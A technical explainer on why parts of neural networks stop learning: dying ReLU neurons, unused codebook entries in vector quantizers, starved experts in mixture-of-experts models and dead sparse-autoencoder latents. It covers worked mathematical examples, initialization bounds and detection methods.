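# Dead Units in Neural Networks: Neurons, Codebook Entries, Experts and Dictionary Latents That Stop Learning

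## What it means for a unit to stop learning

A dead unit is a part of a neural network that has stopped learning because it is never active on any of the data. It may be as small as a single neuron or as large as a subnetwork with millions of parameters. The network as a whole usually keeps improving during training, but its effective capacity, the part that contributes to its output, is smaller than its parameter count suggests. The problem has a different name in each of four settings: "dying ReLU" in ordinary networks, "codebook collapse" in models that compress images or sound into discrete codes, "load imbalance" in mixture-of-experts language models, and "dead latents" in the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to interpret other networks.

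### How a unit learns, and how it stops

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The best-known activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how much the loss would change if each weight or bias changed slightly. An optimizer then shifts each weight and bias in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on a new batch of examples.

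The ReLU has a slope of 1 where a neuron's sum is positive and 0 where it is negative, so the gradient passes through only when the sum is positive. For instance, a neuron with two inputs that always lie between 0 and 1, two weights of 1, and a bias of −3 has a sum that never exceeds −1, so it outputs zero for every example. Raising the bias above −2 would make the neuron active for some inputs and might well lower the loss, but the gradient for the bias is exactly zero, so the optimizer doesn't change it. A single oversized training step can put a neuron in this position, so Google's introductory course *Neural Networks* recommends a lower learning rate (smaller steps) as a precaution.

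The same logic applies to any separately trained part of a network that is active on some inputs and not on others. When such a unit is off for an input, it gets no task gradient from that input. This is harmless if the unit is on for other inputs, because their gradients still update it. A unit that is off for every input gets no task gradient, so it can recover only if the earlier layers shift its inputs, an extra loss term changes its weights, or the people running the training revive it.

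### Four kinds of unit

**Neurons.** In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) counted a neuron as dead once its output became and stayed zero, or very nearly zero, on the whole training set. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 3,904 convolutional neurons (counting each filter as one), on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Dead neurons appeared suddenly and early in training, in greater numbers at high learning rates, and few recovered.

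Dead units reduce a network's capacity to fit its data, though how much this matters depends on whether the network needed that capacity. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained networks in a way that made more neurons die, so that they could delete them. With about 62% of its neurons removed, a ResNet-50 classifier had 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.0% for the full network.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function does not always prevent dead neurons. Most large language models no longer use plain ReLU. According to TDWI's *what happens when parts of a neural network stop working* (2026), a trade-press explainer, they typically use smoother functions such as GELU and SwiGLU, partly because these sidestep the dying-neuron problem. However, *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) found effectively dead neurons in language models with SwiGLU layers and traced them to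 Muon, a popular optimizer that can keep giving tiny updates to neurons whose gradients are already tiny.

**Codebook entries.** A vector quantizer replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed-size list, the codebook. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) uses this technique in an image model called the VQ-VAE. An encoder network turns a 128 by 128 pixel picture into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, the quantizer replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 entries, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those entries. Nine bits can identify any of the 512 entries, so the picture shrinks by a factor of about 43.

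The gradient of the reconstruction loss bypasses the codebook. A separate loss term moves each chosen entry towards the encoder output it replaced, so an entry that is never chosen does not move, even as the encoder keeps changing. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Stationarity* that this drift in the encoder is the root cause of codebook collapse, because each update can move the encoder's outputs away from the unchosen entries until those entries are no longer the nearest to any output. *Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) concedes that the cause is not fully understood, but repeats an earlier account of a "rich getting richer" effect, in which entries close to the encoder's outputs get most of the training signal and the rest fall further behind.

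If only 64 of the 512 codebook entries are in use, each grid position carries at most 6 bits instead of 9. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that inactive entries are associated with worse reconstructions, and that resetting them improved the results. Enlarging the codebook doesn't solve the problem by itself, because larger codebooks tend to leave more of their entries unused.

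**Experts.** In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 384 experts and sends each token to eight of them. It uses 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for any one token (Li, 2026, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*). Experts that the router doesn't pick for a token get no gradient from it.

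*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that, without a balancing mechanism, routers usually send tokens, and with them gradients, to a small subset of the experts. The rarely used experts then occupy memory but contribute little, which defeats the architecture's purpose of adding capacity while keeping compute per token fixed. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the heavily used experts as bottlenecks.

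**Latents.** A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to separate them. One of the main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's internal activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, together with its activation, is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent will represent one recognizable feature.

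*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, gives a typical example. It used a sparse autoencoder with 9,216 latents to represent a Gemini model's text representations, allowing 64 latents to be active per text. On average, 2,713 latents (29%) never fired on the training texts or queries. Adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed reduced this to about 38.

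Dead latents worsen the autoencoder's description of the model under study, because a feature that might have had its own entry is missing from the dictionary or shares an entry with something else. The model itself is unharmed, since the autoencoder is only used to study it.

A ReLU neuron goes dead when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias stays at or below zero, regardless of the other neurons in its layer. A codebook entry or an expert goes dead because others are consistently selected instead, and so does a latent under the common TopK rule, which keeps only the k largest activations for each input. This difference matters for the remedies discussed later.

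### Sparse, dormant, rare or dead

Most of the units above are off most of the time by design. Kimi K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token, and the VQ-VAE uses one of its 512 entries at each grid position. Units in ordinary ReLU networks are often off too. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (2018) measured two kinds of image classifier after training and found that units in layers without skip connections were generally active less than half the time.

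A grid can show a network's activity, with one row per unit, one column per input, and a mark wherever the unit is active. A healthy sparse network has few marks in each column but some in every row, and a dead unit is an empty row. Counting the marks in each column will not reveal dead units. If the router in Kimi K2 sent every token to the same eight experts, each column would still have exactly eight marks, even though the rows for all the other routed experts would be empty.

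Empty rows are not the only rows that look suspicious, and researchers often run several conditions together.

| State | Activity on the data | Task gradient | Effect of deleting the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | None | None, or almost none | None, or almost none |
| Dormant | Very weak compared with the rest of the layer | Sometimes large | Small for now |
| Rare but useful | Clear, on very few inputs | Arrives only with those inputs | Errors on those inputs |
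| Active but redundant | Ordinary | Ordinary | Small, because other units do the same work |

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "dormant" in a study of agents that learn Atari games by trial and error. It calls a neuron dormant if its average activation is small compared with the average for its layer. Such a neuron may still be learning. *PRIME* (2026), on reinforcement learning for drones that provide emergency communications, tracked both activations and gradients in the same training run. In three of the four hidden layers, more neurons had weak activations than had weak gradients. The optimizer was still updating the extra neurons, and a reset based on activation alone would have erased what they had learned. The number of extra neurons depends on the thresholds for weak activation and weak gradient,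 but their existence is reason enough to distinguish dormant neurons from those that have stopped learning.

Mistaking a unit for dead is a more serious error when the unit is rarely active. A latent that responds to one uncommon disease may be inactive for millions of tokens and still be what a medical researcher is looking for. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that counts within a single batch often marked rare, meaningful features as dead, and so judged latents over windows of 10,000 training steps, or ten to fifty million tokens.

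Redundant units cause the opposite mistake, because they pass every check of activity. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature of the network over several latents. Li observes that in mixture-of-experts models with a few large experts, the experts tend to learn the same common skills. Lu and colleagues note that quantizers which all use nearly 100% of their codebooks still differ considerably in quality. High utilization rules out dead units, but it does not show that the capacity is useful.

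### Why the loss curve does not reveal dead units

Dead units are hard to detect from the loss, which is a single number averaged over many examples. The loss keeps falling after some units die because the live units still receive gradients and improve. Removing a dead unit does not change the loss, since the unit contributes nothing to the output. If it is left in place, the parameter count stays the same, and in an ordinary dense layer so do the memory and arithmetic. The network might have reached a lower loss with all its units working, but measuring the difference would require training a second network that differs only in having no dead units.

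Training loss can fall at first even when the whole network is dead. In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019) considered networks that are dead before training starts, so that they give the same output for every input. They proved that gradient-based training turns such a network into the constant that minimizes the loss, which for squared error is the average of the targets. The loss falls as the output approaches that constant, then stops improving. In their demonstration, they trained ten-layer networks with two neurons per layer to compute the absolute value of a number, which such networks can represent perfectly, and more than 90% of 1,000 runs collapsed to a constant.

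Partial death goes unnoticed, but when a whole layer dies, the flat training curve and useless model are hard to miss. The same is true of the image networks in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), which learned a long series of tasks. By task 490, seven of ten runs had lost every unit in the last hidden layer, and no gradient reached any of the hidden layers.

Dewulf and colleagues tested the 8,192 neurons in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2, a language model with 33.4 billion parameters and publicly available weights. They classed about 2,340 of them, more than 28%, as dead because their activations and gradients were very weak. Almost exactly the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, so they are unlikely to be specialized for a particular kind of input. The researchers stress that the check was preliminary, because they had only the finished model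 without its training history. The model's loss per byte of text was in the expected range. That is perhaps unsurprising, since they tested only one layer of a very large network, but it means that more than a quarter of a layer can be idle without anything looking wrong.

Whether it matters that a unit has stopped learning depends on what happens to the model next. Sokar and colleagues removed dormant neurons from their game-playing agents during training without lowering the agents' scores. They then took a network with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a stronger agent. This network got worse as training went on, while a freshly initialized one kept improving at the same task. The two networks differed in more than their dormant neurons, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, it fits the view that a network can do well enough on its present task even after losing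 much of its ability to learn another.

Detecting dead units requires logging each unit's activity over a long stretch of data and deciding how little activity counts as death. The next questions are which remedies revive units and whether reviving them improves the model. Many published models come with no such log, so it is an open question whether conclusions about their capabilities or safety were drawn from networks with fewer working units than anyone realized.

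## Mathematical accounts of why units stop learning

Short calculations can show how a unit dies, either by falling below a threshold or by losing its inputs to other units, and why it tends to stay dead. How often units die is harder to calculate, and most of the exact results apply only to random weights before training.

### How one step can silence a neuron

Take a neuron with one input x, weight w and bias b. Its sum is z = wx + b and its output is a = max(0, z). If the target is d and the loss is half the squared error, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

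new w = w + η · (d − a) · u(z) · x

new b = b + η · (d − a) · u(z)

where u(z) is the slope of the ReLU: 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In a deeper network, a signal from the later layers takes the place of (d − a), but the factor u(z) stays.

Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 and the bias is 0.5. For an example with x = 1 and a target of 0.5, the output is 1.5, which is 1 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the weight to 0.9 and the bias to 0.4, and the output falls to 1.3. With a learning rate of 2, the step changes the weight to −1 and the bias to −1.5. The sum then lies between −2.5 and −1.5 for every input, so u(z) is always zero and both updates vanish, whatever the targets are. The bias change alone would have been enough, because with the weight still at 1 the sum could not have exceeded −0.5.

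The neuron can now recover only if other parameters change, and sometimes even that can't revive it. If the weight is 1 and the bias is −1.5, the neuron will switch on again once the earlier layers learn to send it an input above 1.5. If the weight is −1, it needs an input below −1.5, which an earlier ReLU layer can't supply because its outputs are never negative. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, similarly distinguish tentative from permanent death. They call a network trainable if it has few enough permanently dead neurons for the task.

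A neuron that is active on only a few examples still learns, but slowly. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* analyses the update above for a neuron with several normally distributed inputs and a target that is a linear function of them. Near the solution, the average error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηp per step, where p is the probability that the neuron is active, in all but three of the directions in which the weights and bias can vary. At a learning rate of 0.01, a neuron that is active half the time takes about 139 steps to halve its error in those directions. One that is active 5% of the time takes about 1,390, and at p = 0 the error never shrinks. Raising the learning rate generally can't compensate, because the remaining directions would become unstable.

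The result does not depend on the initial weights, and simulations of the same single neuron matched it near the solution. The analysis treats the rest of the network as fixed, so it explains why a rarely active neuron improves slowly but not how its activity falls to zero.

### Networks that are dead before training

Bad luck with the initial weights can silence a whole network. Consider a network with L layers of N ReLU neurons each, no biases, and independent random weights from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Pick any non-zero input. Flipping the signs of a neuron's weights turns a positive sum into a negative one, and both sets of weights are equally likely, so the neuron is off with probability 1/2. All N neurons in the layer are off with probability 2^(−N). If at least one is on, the next layer gets a non-zero input and the same argument applies there. The network is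 therefore silent on the chosen input with probability

1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L

The probability of failure is 0.94 for a network with ten layers of two neurons and 0.04 for one with ten layers of eight. Each added layer is another place where the network can fail, but adding one neuron to every layer halves the probability of failure at each layer.

Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, call a network alive if at least one input survives to the last layer, so a network can be silent on one input and still be alive. The probability that a network is alive is at least the probability that one particular input survives, which gives a lower bound of (1 − 2^(−N))^L.

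The upper bound follows from the fact that a ReLU layer's outputs are never negative. If the next layer has no positive weight or bias, it outputs zero for every input. A layer has N² weights and N biases, so this happens with probability 2^(−N²−N), or 2^(−N²) if the biases are zero. Any of the L − 1 layers after the first can fail this way, so with zero biases the probability of a live network is at most (1 − 2^(−N²))^(L−1).

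For ten layers of two neurons each, these bounds only place the probability of a live network between 6% and 56%. Rister and Rubin simulated 1,024 random networks for each combination of width and depth, with up to 256 layers, and found that the true probability approaches the lower bound as networks get deeper. They also proved this convergence for networks whose width and depth grow together, but the proof assumes that the variation in a layer's outputs, relative to their mean, shrinks quickly with depth. Their simulations did not show the exponential decay they expected.

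Survival rates in training experiments are also close to the lower bound. Chen, Hao and He (2021), in *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, trained networks with ten hidden layers of two neurons on three simple functions, 1,000 times each. They used He initialization, a standard scheme that scales random weights to the width of the layer. Between 3.2% and 5.6% of the runs avoided collapse to a constant, compared with a lower bound of 5.6%. With 20 layers of four neurons, 22.9% avoided it, compared with a bound of 27.5%. The rates can fall slightly below the bound because some networks that start alive may die during training.

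*Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) estimated the risk of collapse from a million random initializations per setting. About 1% of ten-layer networks collapsed at width 10, more than 10% at width 5 and more than 60% at width 3.

With random biases, a dead network can output a constant other than zero, because a layer that receives only zeros still outputs its positive biases. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* shows that with random non-zero biases, a last ReLU layer of N units outputs all zeros for a given input with probability 2^(−N), however deep the network is. A test for zero outputs would therefore miss most dead networks.

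In *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, Lu and colleagues proved that at a fixed width, the probability that a network starts dead approaches 1 as its depth increases. Rister and Rubin's lower bound shows that a network of any depth is likely to start alive if it is wide enough, and that the required width grows slowly with depth. For at least a 90% chance of starting alive, a width of 7 is enough for 10 layers, 10 for 100 layers, and 14 for 1,000 layers.

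Whole-network death at initialization is therefore a problem of very narrow networks. It cannot account for the dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues found in Laguna-XS.2, where the layer they tested has 8,192 neurons. The bounds have other limits too:

- They describe random weights before training and say nothing about what the optimizer does next.
- They assume independent, symmetric weights and layers of equal width. Rister and Rubin extend them to convolutional networks, where the number of channels replaces the number of neurons in the lower bound.
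- They do not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Neurons can still die in such a network, but the signal has a path around a dead layer.
- They give the probability that the network is dead, not the number of dead neurons in a live one.

The fraction of neurons that start dead depends on how much the inputs differ. A randomly initialized neuron is off for any one input with probability 1/2. If the inputs all point in nearly the same direction, a neuron that is off for one is off for nearly all, so close to half the neurons start dead. Almost none start dead if the inputs point in many directions. Recent work on sparse autoencoders gives a formula for this dependence, derived below.

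### Codebook entries and a moving encoder

A codebook entry learns only if it is closer to some encoder output than every other entry is. Suppose the encoder's outputs are single numbers, half of them 0 and half of them 1, and the codebook has two entries, at 0.5 and 3. The midpoint between the entries is 1.75, so every output is assigned to the entry at 0.5. That entry moves slightly towards each output it receives, so it stays near their average, 0.5. The entry at 3 receives no outputs, and a small shift in its position wouldn't change that. Its gradient is therefore zero and it never moves, even though entries at 0 and 1 would reproduce every output exactly.

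The far entry in this example started in a bad position, but a well-placed entry can also lose its inputs if the encoder changes. Let the encoder's outputs be 0 and 2, with one entry on each. An update to the encoder then lowers both outputs by 1.2, to −1.2 and 0.8. The midpoint between the entries is still 1, so both outputs are assigned to the entry at 0, which moves towards their average of −0.2. As it does, the midpoint falls towards 0.9, which is still above 0.8. The entry at 2 has therefore lost its only output and will not get it back unless the encoder changes again.

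The entry at 2 could have followed its output down if the outputs had fallen more slowly, by 0.1 at a time, with the entries catching up after each step. Rarely used entries are the most vulnerable to being left behind, because the encoder keeps changing between their updates.

In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues give the general version of this argument. When learning from one input changes the encoder's parameters by Δθ, its output for a second input changes by roughly J · Δθ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. If this change moves the output across the boundary between two codebook entries, the second input's old entry loses that input without having received any update. They illustrate the effect with 1,500 points in a plane and 16 entries. As the points drifted towards a target 10 units away along each axis, entries trained with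 the standard update rule failed to keep up.

The argument shows that drift can kill entries, but not that it must or how many will die. The formal proof in *Beyond Stationarity* covers a frozen encoder. It shows that, with suitably shrinking steps, the entries converge to a solution of k-means, a clustering method, in which each entry is the average of the outputs assigned to it. Entries can still be dead in this case, because the gradient for an entry is a sum over the outputs assigned to it and is zero if there are none. The codebook with entries at 0.5 and 3, for example, is a stable resting point. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that training starts from a k-means solution in which every entry has data.

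They also predict that larger batches should help, since more entries get an update before the encoder has moved far. In their experiment with a 64-entry codebook, reconstructions did improve with batch size, but this is indirect support because it measures image quality, not the number of live entries. They also argue that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead entries, which seems too strong. In the example above, even if both outputs had been in the same batch and both entries had been updated, the drop of 1.2 would still have left the entry at 2 without an output.

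*Beyond Stationarity* calls drift the root cause of dead entries, but the mathematics does not establish this. Poor starting positions can produce dead entries without any drift. The argument also does not cover a separate failure, in which the encoder's outputs lose some of their dimensions.

### Experts and the router's feedback loop

Experts can also enter a feedback loop, in which receiving tokens improves an expert and the improvement brings it more tokens. A toy model with two experts, A and B, shows this loop. Each expert is a single adjustable number that starts at 0.2, and the target for every token is 1. The router has one score for each expert. For each token, it adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each score and sends the token to the expert with the higher total. The layer's output is that expert's number multiplied by its routing weight, which comes from applying a softmax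 to the two scores without the noise. A softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

The experts are identical at the start, but A's score is higher by 0.2, which gives it 68% of the tokens. The table shows the results of gradient descent on half the average squared error, with a learning rate of 1.

| Updates so far | Share of tokens going to A | A's number | B's number |
|---|---|---|---|
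| 0 | 68% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 77% | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 84% | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 90% | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.36 | 0.60 |

A has more tokens, so its number rises faster. As that number grows, giving A more weight reduces the loss more, so the gradient raises A's score and lowers B's. B's tokens push the scores in the opposite direction, but their effect is weaker because there are fewer of them and B reduces the loss less. A's share peaks at about 96%, when A has almost nothing left to learn, and B keeps learning from the remaining tokens. Without the noise, A's initial lead of 0.2 would have sent every token to A from the first step, and B's number would have stayed at 0.2 forever.

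Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derived the gradients in a realistic mixture-of-experts layer. The router has one weight vector per expert and scores each expert by taking the dot product of that vector with the token's internal representation, x. When a token goes to an expert, the chain rule gives gradients proportional to x for both the expert's router vector and its input weights. Each therefore accumulates a weighted sum of the representations of the tokens that the expert has processed.

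If the router does not pick an expert for a token, the routing weight is zero, so neither the expert nor its router vector gets a gradient from that token. An unused expert's router vector therefore doesn't move towards the tokens the expert is missing. The toy model differs slightly because its softmax covers both experts and A's tokens push B's score down, but B gets no training from those tokens in either case. Adding a load-balancing loss gives every router vector a gradient on every token, including tokens its expert doesn't receive.

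This derivation shows where gradients go, but not whether routing will collapse. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) come closest to a theorem about the outcome in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*. They studied data that falls into clusters, each with its own simple classification rule. Their model has small convolutional networks as experts and a top-1 router with the same kind of noise as in the toy model. With enough experts and data, there is a high probability that the experts divide into groups, with at least one expert for each cluster, and that the router sends each example to an expert that classifies its cluster well.

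Chen and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, describe load imbalance as self-reinforcing. They remove this feedback loop in their proof by dividing each expert's gradient by its length, so all experts learn at the same speed however many examples they receive. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which every cluster gets a capable expert, but it does not show how likely starvation is under ordinary training.

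Some experts also fell out of use in the paper's own experiment, which trained eight experts on data with four clusters. At the start, each expert received about 2,000 of the 16,000 examples. By the end, four experts had one whole cluster each and the other four had no examples. According to the proof, experts that specialize in the same cluster should share it almost equally, but the proof describes very high-dimensional data and this experiment used only 50 dimensions. Test accuracy was 100%, so the model didn't need the four dead experts. An expert can therefore end up without data because the others already handle the task, as well as through a feedback loop that starves an expert the model needs.

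### Sparse autoencoders: a threshold and a competition

A latent in a TopK sparse autoencoder activates on an input only if its weighted sum is positive and among the k largest for that input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived a formula for how many latents will fail each condition before training starts. The formula explains why the same autoencoder design can have almost no dead latents on one model and more than 70% on another.

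Latents can die because the data has a large average. Suppose that one dimension of a model's activations is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent has a weight of −0.01 on the large dimension, that dimension contributes about −10 to its sum on every input, and the other dimensions almost never add enough to make the sum positive. With a weight of +0.01, the contribution is about +10, and the sum is positive for almost every input. In both cases, the random initial weight largely determines whether the latent is active, and the content of the input has little effect.

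For the general case, let μ be the average activation vector and let σ be the vector of standard deviations, one for each dimension. At the start the biases are zero, so the sum for latent i splits into two parts:

w_i · x = w_i · μ + w_i · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second, the signal, varies. The initial weights w_i form a random vector of length 1. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, where the double bars stand for length. The signals have a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d.

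A latent with a negative shift survives if the signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C is the level that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. The latent is dead if its shift is lower than −C · ‖σ‖/√d. To find the share of latents in that position, divide the cut-off by the standard deviation of the shifts. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

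share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. The ratio γ (gamma) compares the size of the average with the typical variation around it.

The TopK rule raises the bar. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signals can barely change their ranking, and roughly the same k latents come out on top for every input. To be active even once, a latent has to reach the level that only k of the n shifts exceed. That level is t_k standard deviations above zero, where Φ(t_k) = 1 − k/n. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The same steps as before, with this level in place of zero, give

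share dead by TopK ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

At γ = 5, the formulas give 20% dead by ReLU and 94% dead by TopK. At γ = 15, they give 39% and 98%. The TopK figures include the latents that are dead by ReLU, because a latent that is never positive never reaches the top 64. As γ grows, the ReLU share approaches 50%, since half of all random vectors point away from the average. The TopK share approaches 99.2%, which leaves 64 latents alive.

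Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic data, where they could set γ directly. The observed deaths from ReLU closely followed the predicted curve, and the TopK approximation was accurate when γ was above about 3. It made no difference whether they changed γ through the average or the variation.

They then measured γ and the initial share of dead latents for 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, with nothing fitted to the data. This is strong evidence that γ puts layers in roughly the right order, but not that the predicted percentages are right. For AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures and has a γ of about 15, the TopK formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead at initialization, and 98% were. For the middle layer of the protein model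 ESM3, which has a γ of about 8, the formula predicts 97%, but 83% were dead.

Simon and colleagues rescaled every token's activations to a common size before computing γ. This is justified because multiplying a token's activations by a positive number changes neither the signs nor the ranking of its latents. Without the rescaling, large differences in size between tokens inflate σ and make γ look too small. When they skipped this step for the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation between γ and death across layers was negative (−0.61).

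The formulas fail in two known situations. One is when activations have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. Rare large signals then keep alive latents that the formulas predict will be dead. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations above zero instead of about 4.3. Heavy-tailed layers in ESM3 and a related model had 5–15% fewer deaths by ReLU than predicted.

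The opposite error occurs when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, because only latents that line up with those directions can reach the top k. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. Subtracting the average from Evo1's activations should prevent every death that γ accounts for, but 73% of the latents were still dead at initialization. In AlphaFold3, the same step cut initial deaths from 98% to under 5%, which is good evidence that the average caused the deaths there.

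Whether and how quickly a dead latent recovers during training depends on which test it fails. Simon and colleagues followed dead latents on synthetic data with γ = 20. Those that had lost the competition came back within about 200,000 steps, because the live latents' activations shrank enough for the dead ones to compete. Latents whose sums were negative for every input could come back only after the autoencoder's bias, which is subtracted from every input, had learned the average input. This took far longer, and when the researchers froze the bias, those latents never recovered. The two processes also interfered with each other. As the live latents' activations shrank, some fell below zero and those latents died, which offset about half of the recoveries. At a γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

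*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* instead attributes dead latents to dictionary entries that point in similar directions. Many sparse autoencoders keep few latents active with an L1 penalty, a loss term proportional to the total activation. For a given dictionary and input, the ideal activations minimize the sum of this penalty and the reconstruction error. If many dictionary entries are similar, a tiny change in the input can switch the ideal solution from one set of latents to another. The autoencoder computes its activations with a single layer, which cannot follow these jumps. Latents then get stuck below zero, where they have no gradient.

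The evidence includes a synthetic test with 1,024 true directions in 256 dimensions. All the methods tested worked reasonably well when the directions were independent, but TopK autoencoders lost more than 95% of their latents when the directions were very similar (an expected overlap of 0.9). Part of this loss may be the effect Simon and colleagues describe, because the test makes the directions similar by adding the same component to all of them. Unless positive and negative coefficients cancel out, this component also gives the data a large mean, so γ rises with the overlap. Repeating the test after subtracting the mean would help separate the two explanations.

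### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

In all four cases, a small change to a dead unit's own weights does not make it active on any input, so the gradient of the task loss with respect to those weights is zero, even if a large change would lower the loss. The unit can then recover only if something else changes: the earlier layers for a neuron, the encoder or neighbouring entries for a codebook entry, the router's scores for an expert, and the shared bias or live latents for an autoencoder latent.

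A threshold sets no limit on how many neurons can be active, so a revived neuron does not displace others. TopK, nearest-entry assignment and top-1 routing fix the number of active units for each input, so a revived unit can be active only on inputs where it replaces a unit that was already working. This competition does not make death inevitable, because a dictionary that activates 64 latents per input can still use all 8,192 across many different inputs.

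The "rich getting richer" explanation fits experts best. An expert that receives more tokens becomes more capable, so the router learns to send it more. A codebook entry gains only a better position, and its advantage stops growing once it reaches the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. A ReLU neuron gains nothing directly when its neighbours die. Dead neurons can, however, block the gradient in a way that dead codebook entries and experts do not, because if every neuron in a layer is dead, no gradient reaches the earlier layers unless there is a path around that layer.

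The γ calculation partly applies to ordinary networks. Its ReLU half holds for any layer with random weights and no biases, and hidden layers in ReLU networks receive inputs that are never negative, so their average is not zero. Some neurons may therefore start dead for the same reason that latents do. But a sparse autoencoder learns from the fixed activations of a finished model, while neurons, experts and codebook entries receive inputs from layers that are still learning. Encoder drift therefore cannot explain dead latents. Subtracting the average once at the start also suits an autoencoder better than a codebook, because the outputs of a codebook's encoder would soon move away from any average measured before training.

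## How dead units are counted and what the counts miss

The number of dead units counted in a network depends on what researchers record for each unit, how much data they check, and how inactive a unit must be before they call it dead. These choices differ between kinds of unit, and often between papers on the same kind. The table lists the common detection methods.

| Unit | Detector | What it records | Usual window | Threshold | Typical error |
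|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Zero-output test | Largest output of each neuron | The training set, or a few hundred to a few thousand examples from it | Zero, or a small cut-off such as 0.01 | Counts rare neurons as dead if the sample is small |
| Neuron | Dormancy score | Average output divided by the layer's average | A sample of recent inputs | A chosen fraction, τ, such as 0.1 | Includes weak neurons that are still learning, omits saturated ones |
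| Neuron | Gradient test | Size of the gradient for the neuron's weights | One or more batches | Zero, or a small fraction of the layer's average | Includes healthy neurons that have little left to learn |
| Codebook entry | Utilization | Share of entries chosen at least once | A batch or a validation set | One assignment | Treats an entry chosen once like one chosen constantly |
| Codebook entry | Usage perplexity | Evenness of use, as an equivalent number of entries | A batch or a validation set | None | Does not give the number of dead entries |
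| Codebook entry | Assignment counts | Number of inputs assigned to each entry | A batch, a running average or a validation set | A chosen minimum | Changes with the minimum |
| Expert | Load fraction | Share of tokens sent to each expert | Usually one batch | For example, 10% of an even share | Includes experts that still learn slowly |
| Expert | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean | Usually one batch | None | Barely changes if one expert of many dies |
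| Expert | MaxVio | Excess load of the busiest expert, relative to the mean | Usually one batch | None | Measures overload, not starvation |
| Latent | Silence window | Tokens since the latent last fired | For example, 10 million tokens | No firing | Counts very rare latents as dead |

### Rare units and short windows

A unit that never fires in a sample may be dead or merely rare. Suppose it fires on a fraction f of all tokens, and the tokens are independent. The probability that it stays silent for N tokens is

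(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

The probability that a unit with firing rate f never fires in N tokens falls to 5% when fN is about 3. If a unit never fires in N tokens, we can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that f is below about 3/N.

Under a common rule for sparse autoencoders, a latent is dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. Such a latent could still fire on up to 3 tokens in 10 million (the 95% upper bound). A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in that window, so if a dictionary has 1,000 of them, the rule will label about 370 dead. Over 100 million tokens, all 1,000 would almost certainly fire at least once.

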